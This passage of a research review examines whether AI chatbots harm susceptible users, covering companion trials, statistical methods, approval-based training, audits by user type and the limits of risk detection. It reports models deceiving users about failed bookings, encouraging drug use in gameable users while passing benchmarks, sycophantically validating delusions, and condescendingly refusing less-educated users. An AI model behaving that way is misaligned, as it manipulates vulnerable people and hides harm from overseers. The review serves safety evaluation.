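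Other trials have found benefits. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, six weeks with a wellbeing app improved students' positive mood and sense of belonging compared with a control group. The size of any benefit depends on what the comparison group does. For example, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared 21 days of using the companion chatbot Replika with playing word games such as Wordle. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than YouTube or a journal did, and about as much as a human stranger. It also covers a trial in which daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer worked better than texting with a chatbot.

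One source of unequal susceptibility may be the activity that chatbot use replaces. A chatbot could make one person less lonely if it replaces an evening of television, and another person lonelier if it replaces an evening with friends.

### Companion-like behavior and dependence

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomized the chatbot's behavior more finely, using five levels of "relationship-seeking" from cold and formal to warm and personal. They set the level by adjusting the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional topics or government policy.

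After a month, the warmer versions made no detectable difference to emotional health compared with the colder ones (0.00 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). But people with the warmer versions were sadder when each week's conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. Emotional topics left people with slightly worse emotional health than policy topics did, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with a separate group who talked to the AI only once suggests that people with emotional topics missed out on a benefit rather than being harmed, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between these two groups.

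Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each participant's "liking" (how likeable and engaging they found the AI) and "wanting" (how sad they felt at the end of the week's conversations) rose or fell over the month. For 23 percent of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency.

This percentage alone doesn't show that a minority is especially susceptible. Wanting rose for 68 percent of participants and liking fell for 41 percent. If the two had been unrelated, 28 percent would have shown both, but only 23 percent did. The classification also uses only the direction of each trend, so a person whose ratings barely moved counts the same as one whose sadness doubled.

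The comparison between randomized versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the dependency pattern, an increase of roughly 4 percentage points. For warmer versions and emotional topics together, it was one more for every 11 people. The AI's behavior therefore contributed to the pattern, but this could happen even if everyone were equally susceptible. If the warmer versions changed everyone's trends by the same small amount, people who were already close to the cutoff would still move into the dependency category.

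The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Tailored to you*, a study of 992 people who received relationship advice from an AI over five days. How close people felt to the AI and how useful they found it changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not the AI had personal information about them.

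### Frequent users and distressed users

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether frequent users are more easily swayed. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic.

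The ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it, but it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82 percent had expected it to drive people apart. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it did not clearly leave them further apart than having no chatbot did.

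Participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did (p = 0.02). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users learn to discount the flattery and keep the information. The study did not randomize frequency of use, so frequent users may already have been better at weighing advice. The tasks were also short and had little emotional content, so someone who discounts flattery about an investment may not do so about a failing marriage. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that heavy users are the most susceptible to every harm.

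In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared people with different levels of distress. They recruited 102 people in Australia who had already used role-play companions, chatbots that take on a character's personality. An algorithm sorted participants by depression, loneliness and social anxiety into a healthy group of 57, a mainly anxious group of 12, a mildly distressed group of 10, and a group of 23 who scored high on all three measures. Everyone talked to a character daily for a week and then stopped for a week.

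Mood generally rose during each day's sessions. Over the first week, depression scores fell in the mildly distressed group and in the group that scored high on every measure. The study had no comparison group without a companion, so these drops could be regression to the mean.

Deng and colleagues report that depression then rebounded in the mildly distressed group once the conversations stopped, and they present this as a warning about vulnerable users. The evidence is very weak. The group had 10 people, and the reported p-value of 0.040 doesn't match the reported test statistic (Z = 1.05), which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29 and would be no evidence of a rebound. The anxious group's mood declined between the first and sixth days (p = 0.024), but that was one of more than a dozen such tests.

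A moderation tool flagged 24 percent of the healthy group's exchanges as risky, mostly for violence or harassment, compared with 6 to 12 percent in the other groups. Much of this may have been harmless role-play, so a person's exposure to flagged content is a poor measure of how much it harms them.

### Why trials miss differences between people

Suppose that a trial divides N people equally between two arms and that the outcome has a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the average effect is 2σ/√N. To find out whether lonely people respond differently, researchers might split the participants into two equal halves, lonely and not lonely:

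1. Each half's effect rests on N/2 people, so its standard error is 2σ/√(N/2), which is √2 times as large.
2. The interaction is one half's effect minus the other's. Subtracting two independent estimates adds their variances, which multiplies the standard error by √2 again.
3. The standard error of the interaction is therefore 4σ/√N, twice that of the average effect.

A trial just large enough to detect an average effect needs four times as many participants to detect an interaction of the same size, and 16 times as many to detect one half that size, because halving a standard error takes four times as many people. The sycophancy trial had about 340 people in each arm. That gave it an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations between the effects on people with weak and strong social ties, which is more than twice the trial's average effect.

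How precisely researchers can identify the susceptible people matters even more. In the example used throughout, ten users in 1,000 lose 50 points of wellbeing, on a scale with a standard deviation of 20. The table shows roughly how many participants a trial would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting that a group containing all the susceptible users fares worse than everyone else:

| Group the researchers compare with everyone else | Share of participants | Average loss in the group | Participants needed |
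|---|---|---|---|
| Only the susceptible users | 1% | 50 points | 500 |
| A wider group that includes them all | 10% | 5 points | 7,000 |
| Half of all participants, including them all | 50% | 1 point | 50,000 |

The first figure is optimistic, because such a trial would include only about five susceptible people. But the table shows why comparisons of broad groups, such as people above and below average loneliness, so often find no difference. Recruiting extra people from a small high-risk group would reduce the total needed.

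Researchers who don't know whom to look for can compare the spread of scores in the two arms. If an assistant changes everyone's score by the same amount, the whole distribution moves but its spread stays the same. In general,

variance with the assistant = variance without it + variance of the individual effects + 2 × covariance of the effects with scores without it

A real difference in variance between randomized arms therefore means that the assistant affects some people more than others. Rare, severe harm can be easier to detect from a change in variance than from a change in the mean. In the same example, the variance of the individual effects is 0.01 × 0.99 × 50², or about 25. If the ten people are otherwise typical, the variance of wellbeing rises from 400 to 425. If scores are also bell-shaped, detecting this rise would take roughly 9,000 people in each arm, compared with 25,000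 to detect the half-point fall in the mean.

Variances can be equal even when people respond differently. If the people who lose most would otherwise have had the highest scores, the covariance between those scores and the effect is negative, and it can cancel the variance added by differences in the effect. The result also depends on the scale, since people who score close to the minimum can't fall much further.

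### Repeated measurements of one person

Social media researchers have gone further in measuring effects person by person. Li and colleagues summarize one theory of these differences, the Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model, in which the effects of media vary with personal characteristics, stage of development and social circumstances. Beyens and colleagues estimated a separate association for each adolescent and found that 46 percent felt better after passive social media use, 10 percent felt worse and 44 percent felt no different.

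Measurement noise can produce a similar split. With at most 42 surveys per person, an estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.16. Suppose every adolescent had the same true correlation of 0.09, and researchers counted any estimate within 0.11 of zero as no difference. About 45 percent would appear to feel better, 11 percent worse and 44 percent no different, even though all of them responded identically. This example uses invented cutoffs to show how large a split noise could produce, and it doesn't show that the differences Beyens and colleagues found are unreal.

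Researchers can allow for noise by subtracting it:

variance of true effects = variance of estimated effects − average squared standard error

Suppose that people use an assistant on 14 randomly chosen days, go without it on 14 others, and rate their mood every evening on a 100-point scale. If a person's mood typically varies by 15 points from day to day, the estimate of the assistant's effect on that person has a standard error of 5.7 points. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 7 points across participants, subtracting the error variance leaves a standard deviation of about 4 points for the true effects (the square root of 7² − 5.7²). People would then differ in susceptibility, but by much less than the raw estimates suggest. Such a trial could measure how widely effects vary even if it could not reliably identify the individuals the assistant had harmed.

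Estimating each person's effect again in a later period is a further check, because lasting differences between people should reappear, while noise should be unrelated from one period to the next. When Pouwels and colleagues did this with the same adolescents after six months, the correlations between the two sets of individual effects were only 0.05 to 0.25.

Alternating days with and without the assistant would work better for studying mood than loneliness. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, the 14-day group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the other group two weeks after people were free to use AI again. If the effects of going without AI last that long, loneliness on a day with the assistant would still reflect earlier days without it, and comparing the two kinds of day would understate the effect on each person.

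## Can an assistant treat susceptible users worse while its average scores look good?

An assistant can earn good average scores and still treat susceptible users worse, because it writes each reply in response to what the user has told it. The shared baseline hazard of frailty theory therefore doesn't apply, and each user's risk depends on two things:

risk for one person = frailty × hazard of the replies that person gets

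If a user is ten times as frail as a typical user and gets replies that are five times as hazardous, that user's risk is 50 times as high. A researcher who assumed that everyone got the same replies would attribute the whole difference to frailty, although the developer could remove the fivefold difference in hazard by changing the replies.

Suppose a safety test consists of 1,000 conversations, 20 of them with susceptible users. A model that gives harmful replies to those 20 users and good replies to everyone else scores 98 percent. A model that gives harmful replies in 20 random conversations gets the same score, but probably none of those conversations are with susceptible users.

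Models seem to act on guesses about the user. *Social Priors* (2026) cites evidence that sycophancy comes from often unstated assumptions, most commonly that the user wants validation. However, a model with antisocial training was more likely than others to assume this, but was no more sycophantic.

### Training on approval that a model can game

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how training could produce a model that targets susceptible users without anyone intending it. They studied what happens when a company trains a model to win approval from its users, such as a thumbs-up, as well as from paid raters. Language models played all the users:

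1. One model wrote the opening situations, and others played the users and rated the replies.
2. The model in training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replied to these users.
3. A training algorithm made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely.
4. The researchers repeated the cycle with the updated model until approval stopped rising.

In one scenario, users confided in a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. In others, they asked whether to try something harmful, discussed politics, or tried to book travel through a chatbot whose booking tool had failed. The researchers call users "gameable" if harmful replies can win their approval. When every user was gameable, the model learned to behave harmfully in all four scenarios, such as by encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded.

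Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users gameable. The model saw background notes implying that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behavior while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the notes did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

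A simplified example shows why training favors this. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users approve only of encouragement, and the other 980 approve only of sound advice:

| What the model does | Approval from the 20 | Approval from the 980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0 | 980 | 980 |
| Encourages everyone | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Encourages the 20 and gives the rest sound advice | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

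An assistant that targets the 20 gameable users gains their approval and loses none from the other 980, who never see those replies. Having a large majority of sensible users therefore does not protect the few who are gameable.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. In the 2 percent experiment, the model's scores were the same as before training. Adding safety examples until they made up as much as 75 percent of the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy scenario. The researchers also used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This helped in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the model being trained stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of traveling instead.

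The researchers chose what each simulated user would approve of, so the experiment shows what training can do if gameable users exist, but not how common they are. The result is also early and comes mostly from one model with 8 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the scenarios and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmful each model's replies were to gameable users than to the others. Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy scenario (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in the scenarios about harmful choices and politics (0.81 and 0.72).

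In the therapy scenario, the model was told that it was a therapist and that the user was easily swayed. In the scenario about harmful choices, it had to infer that the user was easily swayed from how strongly their writing seemed to ask for validation. When the researchers added the therapist role and the explicit description to this second scenario and removed the difference in writing style, the pattern came close to that of the therapy scenario. Larger models seem better both at heeding an explicit warning about a vulnerable user and at exploiting subtle signs of vulnerability.

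The models' replies before training did little to predict which models would later exploit users, and most of the seven safety benchmarks the researchers checked did not predict it either. The main exception was a sycophancy benchmark. Models with safer scores on it exploited users much less in the scenario about harmful choices (−0.87). Eshuijs and colleagues again simulated the users' approval, and these ratings agreed poorly with a second model's. Their largest model was also far smaller than today's leading assistants, so the trends with size may not continue.

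### User approval in real products

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a version of Meta's assistant partly on the heart reactions that real users leave on about 0.1 percent of its messages. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28 percent more of them, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When this training went too far, the model added sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Hearts were especially common in some kinds of conversation, including those in which people bonded with the AI, so people who confide in an assistant may have a disproportionate influence on such training.

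Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) concludes that predicted user approval is unsuitable as a direct training target, partly because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers used these predictions only to help rank candidate replies.

OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

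OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good before the release. In an A/B test, which compares two versions among real users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

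The update seems to have made GPT-4o more agreeable in general, so the episode does not show that the model singled out susceptible users. Many people like being agreed with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted a sycophantic model more, and that none of the measured user traits significantly changed this effect.

But an A/B test can easily miss harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, so a test with 10,000 users would include about seven of them. Some of the seven might well give a thumbs-up to an assistant that endorsed their delusions.

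OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let behavior problems block a release even when A/B tests looked good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, acknowledged that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. The company's list of changes did not include breaking down test results by type of user. An average sycophancy score would probably have caught the April update, which changed the model's behavior broadly, but Williams and colleagues' targeted model passed that kind of test.

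### Audits that vary the user

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models for unequal treatment by giving them the same multiple-choice questions with different short biographies of the person asking. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate for people with little education and for non-native English speakers than they were without a biography. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users about 11 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent without a biography. The researchers judged about 44 percent of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking.

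A benchmark without biographies would have shown only the better result. Still, few people start by giving an assistant their biography, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the ones they generated may be caricatures that exaggerate the effect. The paper appeared at a conference in January 2026, but the models they tested were from 2024.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* comes closer to measuring the harms that arise in long conversations. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six intentions, such as seeking agreement with a belief or permission for a risky act. Simulated users with each of the 30 combinations talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations. Another model rated the chatbots' replies for 13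 kinds of mental health risk.

Replies were most concerning for users with psychosis or mania and least concerning for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Grok 3 and Grok 4 behaved much like the other chatbots with users who had OCD, but far worse with manic users. An audit that simulated only people with OCD would have missed this difference.

The researchers call the pattern behind the worst results a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which replies that would support most people reinforce one person's problem, as when a chatbot repeatedly validates the suspicions of someone prone to psychosis. Concern ratings rose as conversations went on. Each conversation ended once the simulated user had drawn out a serious failure, so the later turns came from conversations in which the chatbot had gone longest without one. The rise would probably have been steeper if conversations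 had continued after a serious failure.

When the researchers rewrote the first seriously concerning reply to make it safer, the chatbot's next five replies were also less concerning, but only by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale.

The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so the University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warns against using the results to estimate how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. Comparisons between vulnerabilities also depend on how extreme each simulated user was. If the simulated manic users proposed more dangerous plans than the depressed ones, chatbots could score worse with mania even if they were equally careful with both groups.

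The audit also tested the chatbots through programming interfaces instead of the apps that people use. This may matter because *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) finds that sycophancy depends on how a person accesses the model.

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied real users rather than simulated ones, analyzing about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. The GPT-4.1 conversations came from 110 people who talked each week for four weeks to a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions. When these people expressed inner distress, the estimated chance that the chatbot asked a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. Instead, it increasingly set boundaries or referred them to outside help.

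When something in users' lives had upset them, GPT-4.1 also asked fewer follow-up questions, by 27 points, if they had scored high on depression, anxiety and loneliness. Replika, by contrast, asked high-risk users more questions about inner distress. Chu and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because some groups were small. They did not measure whether fewer questions made anyone worse off, and a chatbot that remembers earlier sessions may have less need to ask.

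### When everyone gets the same advice

An assistant can also fail susceptible users by treating them like everyone else. Kempermann and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. A grading model rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once without a profile of the user and once with one. Ratings of the same replies fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the profile described a highly vulnerable person, but stayed the same or rose when it described someone with low vulnerability.

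Describing the user's circumstances in the question closed only part of this gap. When the researchers added up to five personal details, ratings for highly vulnerable people rose to almost 4, still about a point below the ratings from a grader who did not know the user. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tests whether replies are safe for a particular user, and models averaged only 18.6 percent on its benchmark.

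In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied the same rating scale to real conversations from people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For 5,657 health conversations, they could build a profile from what the user had told ChatGPT earlier. About a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk without the profile were rated high-risk with it, while 6 to 10 percent of those rated high-risk became low-risk. The high-risk share rose most for fitness advice (26 to 30 percentage points), followed by emotional wellbeing (14 to 24 points).

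Without profiles, the high-risk share also rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, whereas newer models mostly did better in the audit with simulated users. The two studies tested different things, and people may have asked the newer models harder health questions.

Both studies of advice used a model to judge danger, and neither measured what happened to anyone. Comparisons between groups can still be valid if the grader is equally strict about everyone, because its error cancels out, but a grader that becomes stricter whenever a profile mentions an illness will find a gap even where the advice is suitable. Kempermann and colleagues did not check their grader against experts. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked 128 high-risk ratings by hand and found a specific fault in each conversation, but those ratings were made without profiles. Giving the grader another user's profile would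 help test for this bias. If the ratings fell just as far, the grader would be reacting to the mention of illness rather than to a mismatch between the advice and the person.

Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. In the audit with simulated users, 27 clinicians rated samples of the conversations. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the grading model's but at only 0.41 with one another's. The grading model was therefore about as reliable as a single clinician, which is enough to detect large differences between groups but not to determine whether one reply was harmful.

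The audit's main graders and simulated users were Claude models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best score, 1.02 on a scale where 1 means no concern. When the researchers had GPT-5 play the users and do the grading, Claude scored 1.9. That was still better than any other chatbot's score in the original audit, but the researchers retested only Claude, so the other chatbots' scores came from different graders and simulated users.

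### Testing by type of user

An average can improve while susceptible users fare much worse. Suppose that 2 percent of users are susceptible and that an assistant gives harmful replies in 2 percent of all conversations, whoever the user is. A new version lowers this rate to 1 percent for most people but raises it to 40 percent for susceptible users. The average falls from 2 percent to 1.78 percent, so the new version looks safer. The right test depends on how the average hides the harm:

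| Failure | Why an average score can hide it | Test that could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies go mainly to a small group | The group barely affects the total | The same request from users who differ in one trait |
| Standard advice is dangerous for some people | The grader doesn't know who asked | Grading with and without the user's circumstances |
| Replies get worse over a long conversation | The test scores only one reply | Scoring every turn, separately for each type of user |
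| Users approve of harmful replies | Approval counts as success | Rating harm separately from approval |

Such tests need enough conversations with each type of user. A sample that mirrored the user population would need 10,000 conversations to include 200 with a group that makes up 2 percent of users. Simulating 200 conversations with each type requires fewer conversations overall, and the developer can still calculate the overall average by weighting each type's result by its share of users. If none of the 200 conversations with a type goes wrong, the true failure rate for that type could still be as high as 1.5 percent, by the rule of three.

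Testers can compare only the types of user they think of, but a model may respond to a cue they didn't list, such as writing style. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting replies to the kinds of conversation used in training, which outside auditors usually can't see. Developers could also report the average score for the 1 percent of users who got the worst replies, without naming groups in advance.

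## Can a company tell which users are susceptible?

Companies can detect some of the distress that users put into words, but there is little evidence that they can tell in advance which users an assistant will harm. Predicting suicide is a similar problem, and researchers have tried to do it for decades with poor results. Users at risk are also so rare that even a very accurate detector could flag mostly people who are not at risk.

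### Why most flags can be wrong

Sensitivity is the share of at-risk people a detector flags, and specificity is the share of people not at risk it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are at risk. It depends on both the detector and how common the risk is.

Suppose that 0.07 percent of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. That is 700 people. A detector with a sensitivity of 90 percent flags 630 of them and misses 70. The number of false flags depends on its specificity:

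| Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | about 9,990 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 630 | about 1,000 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 630 | about 100 | 86% |

At 99 percent specificity, most flags are wrong because the detector flags 1 percent of the 999,300 unaffected users, or about 10,000 people, but only 630 affected users. Catching all 700 affected users would raise its positive predictive value only to 6.5 percent. Among 800 million weekly users, the detector would wrongly flag about 8 million people a week.

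OpenAI describes this trade-off in a footnote to its estimates, using "precision" for positive predictive value and "recall" for sensitivity. To get useful recall, the company has to tolerate some false positives. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one in 10,000 people, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. With 99 percent sensitivity and specificity, only about 1 percent of that test's positive results would be correct.

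A detector can look far better in testing than in use. If half the conversations in a test came from people with psychosis or mania, the detector in the table's first row would be correct in 99 percent of the cases it flagged, compared with 6 percent among users in general. False flags also accumulate when a company checks every week. If they fell on unaffected users at random, about 41 percent of those users would be flagged at least once in a year. The true share would probably be lower, because the same people, such as novelists writing about madness, would set off the detector repeatedly.

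### Detecting distress, predicting harm and estimating age

A company can look for distress users have already expressed, try to predict who will be harmed later, or estimate whether a user belongs to a group such as minors. Expressed distress should be the easiest to find, since the evidence is in the text. But OpenAI's October 2025 announcement gives no sensitivity or specificity for its detectors. If the announcement's 0.07 percent figure is a simple count of flagged users, specificity must be at least 99.93 percent, because otherwise false flags alone would exceed that total. Specificity could be lower if OpenAI corrected the count for errors.

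The announcement reports that clinicians agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. They were judging replies, not users, but as much disagreement about users would make it hard to establish the right answers for scoring a detector of susceptible users.

*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) is a small academic test of whether a general-purpose model can detect signs that a user is forming a one-sided emotional bond with a chatbot. The model evaluated each dialogue five times, and the researchers compared stricter and looser rules for combining the five verdicts. It sometimes flagged a dialogue from the user's first message. The test used 30 dialogues, all written by Claude. Even if a detector raised no false flags in 30 ordinary dialogues, its true false-flag rate could be as high as 10 percent, by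 the rule of three. Showing that the rate is at most 0.1 percent, which is a specificity of at least 99.9 percent, would take about 3,000 ordinary dialogues without a false flag.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, describes a test of a deployed system. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but no parent received an alert. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that some of these conversations lasted an hour. The test covered every step from message to alert, so the detector may have flagged the conversations and a later step may have failed.

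A detector for minors is more useful because minors are much more common than people in a psychotic episode. If 10 percent of a million users are minors, a detector with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity would flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so two-thirds of its flags would be right. For an equally accurate detector of psychosis or mania, about 1 percent of flags would be right.

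OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced an age-prediction system for ChatGPT in January. The system uses signals such as the hours when a user is active, how long the account has existed and the age given at signup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that by August OpenAI was extending its teen version to every under-18 it could detect. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults whom the system mistook for teenagers, but such reports don't show how often it makes errors.

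None of these tasks measures susceptibility itself. A company that detects distress or age has to assume that the people it finds are susceptible, but the assistant may be helping someone in acute distress, and most minors probably come to no serious harm. To find out who is susceptible, the company would have to compare how similar people fare with and without the assistant.

### What suicide research found

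Suicide is the best-studied comparison for predicting later harm. In *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors*, Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues (2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years and found that prediction was only slightly better than chance and had not improved over that time. A common measure of prediction is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who later has the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. *Predicting Lifetime Suicide Attempts in a Community Sample of Adolescents* reports Franklin and colleagues' AUCs for suicide attempts as 0.49 to 0.61.

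Those studies mostly tested one risk factor at a time, but according to the review *Suicide risk assessment*, no therapist would judge a patient on only one or two factors. Risk scales combine several factors, but they have not performed well either. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence, including a 2017 meta-analysis by Carter and colleagues, that these scales have modest sensitivity and low positive predictive value.

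Franklin and colleagues hoped that machine learning would do better. Spittal and colleagues tested this by pooling 53 studies, most of them based on medical records or registries. In studies that followed people over time, the algorithms had a sensitivity of 45 percent for suicide and 46 percent for self-harm treated in hospital, so they missed more than half the people who went on to die by suicide or be treated for self-harm. Specificity was 95 percent for both outcomes, and the AUC was 0.69 for suicide and 0.80 for self-harm. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are no better than the older scales.

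Self-harm algorithms looked much better in case-control studies, which compare people who have had the outcome with people who haven't. Their sensitivity in these studies was 82 percent. Spittal and colleagues warn that this design overestimates accuracy, and developers who test a chatbot's detector on hand-picked crises and ordinary chats could overestimate its accuracy in the same way. The evidence is also weak overall, since Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

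The positive likelihood ratio makes it possible to apply these results to other populations. It is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), and it shows how much a flag raises the odds that a person is at risk:

odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

The pooled ratios ranged from 6.5 to 9.9. Spittal and colleagues calculated what a ratio of 10 would mean for different groups:

| Outcome within a year | Share of people who have it | Share of flagged people who have it |
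|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The earlier example assumed a psychosis detector with 99 percent specificity and a likelihood ratio of 90, which is more accurate than suicide prediction typically is. If an assistant's million users had the general population's suicide rate, 100 of them would die by suicide in a year. An algorithm with the pooled accuracy would flag 45 of those 100, along with about 50,000 other people.

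Several clinical guidelines have advised against using such predictions to decide who gets care. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends that a professional assess the needs of every patient who has self-harmed, instead of sorting patients into high and low risk. The US Preventive Services Task Force does not advise family doctors to screen their patients for suicide risk. The US Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, does recommend asking all patients over 12 in behavioral health services about suicidal thoughts, but this is closer to detecting current distress than to forecasting it. Spittal and colleagues found that the newer algorithms gave no reason to change the advice against sorting patients by predicted risk.

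### What users tell only an assistant

An assistant's developer has information that a hospital lacks. Medical records cover occasional visits, but a user may talk to an assistant every day for months, and some people tell it things they tell nobody else.

MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know that she was suicidal, but she had told ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist called Harry. Months after her death, her friend found the conversations on her laptop. They filled nearly 1,800 pages, and much of the text was ordinary requests for recipes or help with job applications.

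An algorithm using Rottenberg's medical records would have had less information than ChatGPT did. She stated her suicidal thoughts openly, and ChatGPT urged her to seek professional help and gave her a crisis line number. ChatGPT therefore detected the danger when replying to her, but no person who could have helped her learned of it. Her mother believes Rottenberg might have confided in people if she hadn't had the chatbot. Nobody can check this, but if her mother is right, talking to ChatGPT kept the signs from her family while giving OpenAI a chance to notice them.

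The case shows how much an assistant's records can contain, but not how well they would predict deaths. People read her conversations because she died, and many users who write similar things survive. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* describes meta-analyses in which suicidal thoughts were only weakly associated with later suicide. Among patients with mood disorders, the odds ratio was 1.49, and the confidence interval included 1, which would mean no association.

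If ChatGPT's 800 million users have the general population's suicide rate, about 1,500 of them die by suicide each week. OpenAI's figures imply that 1.2 million show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Even if everyone who died had shown these signs that week, only about 1 in 800 of those who showed them would have died. The other 799 may still need help, so detecting their distress is worthwhile even without predicting who will die.

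### The Brooks transcripts

A company can also look for signs of trouble in what its assistant writes. With ChatGPT's encouragement, Allan Brooks came to believe over three weeks in May 2025 that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the world's fate depended on him. Brooks was a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the full transcript, which is over a million words long.

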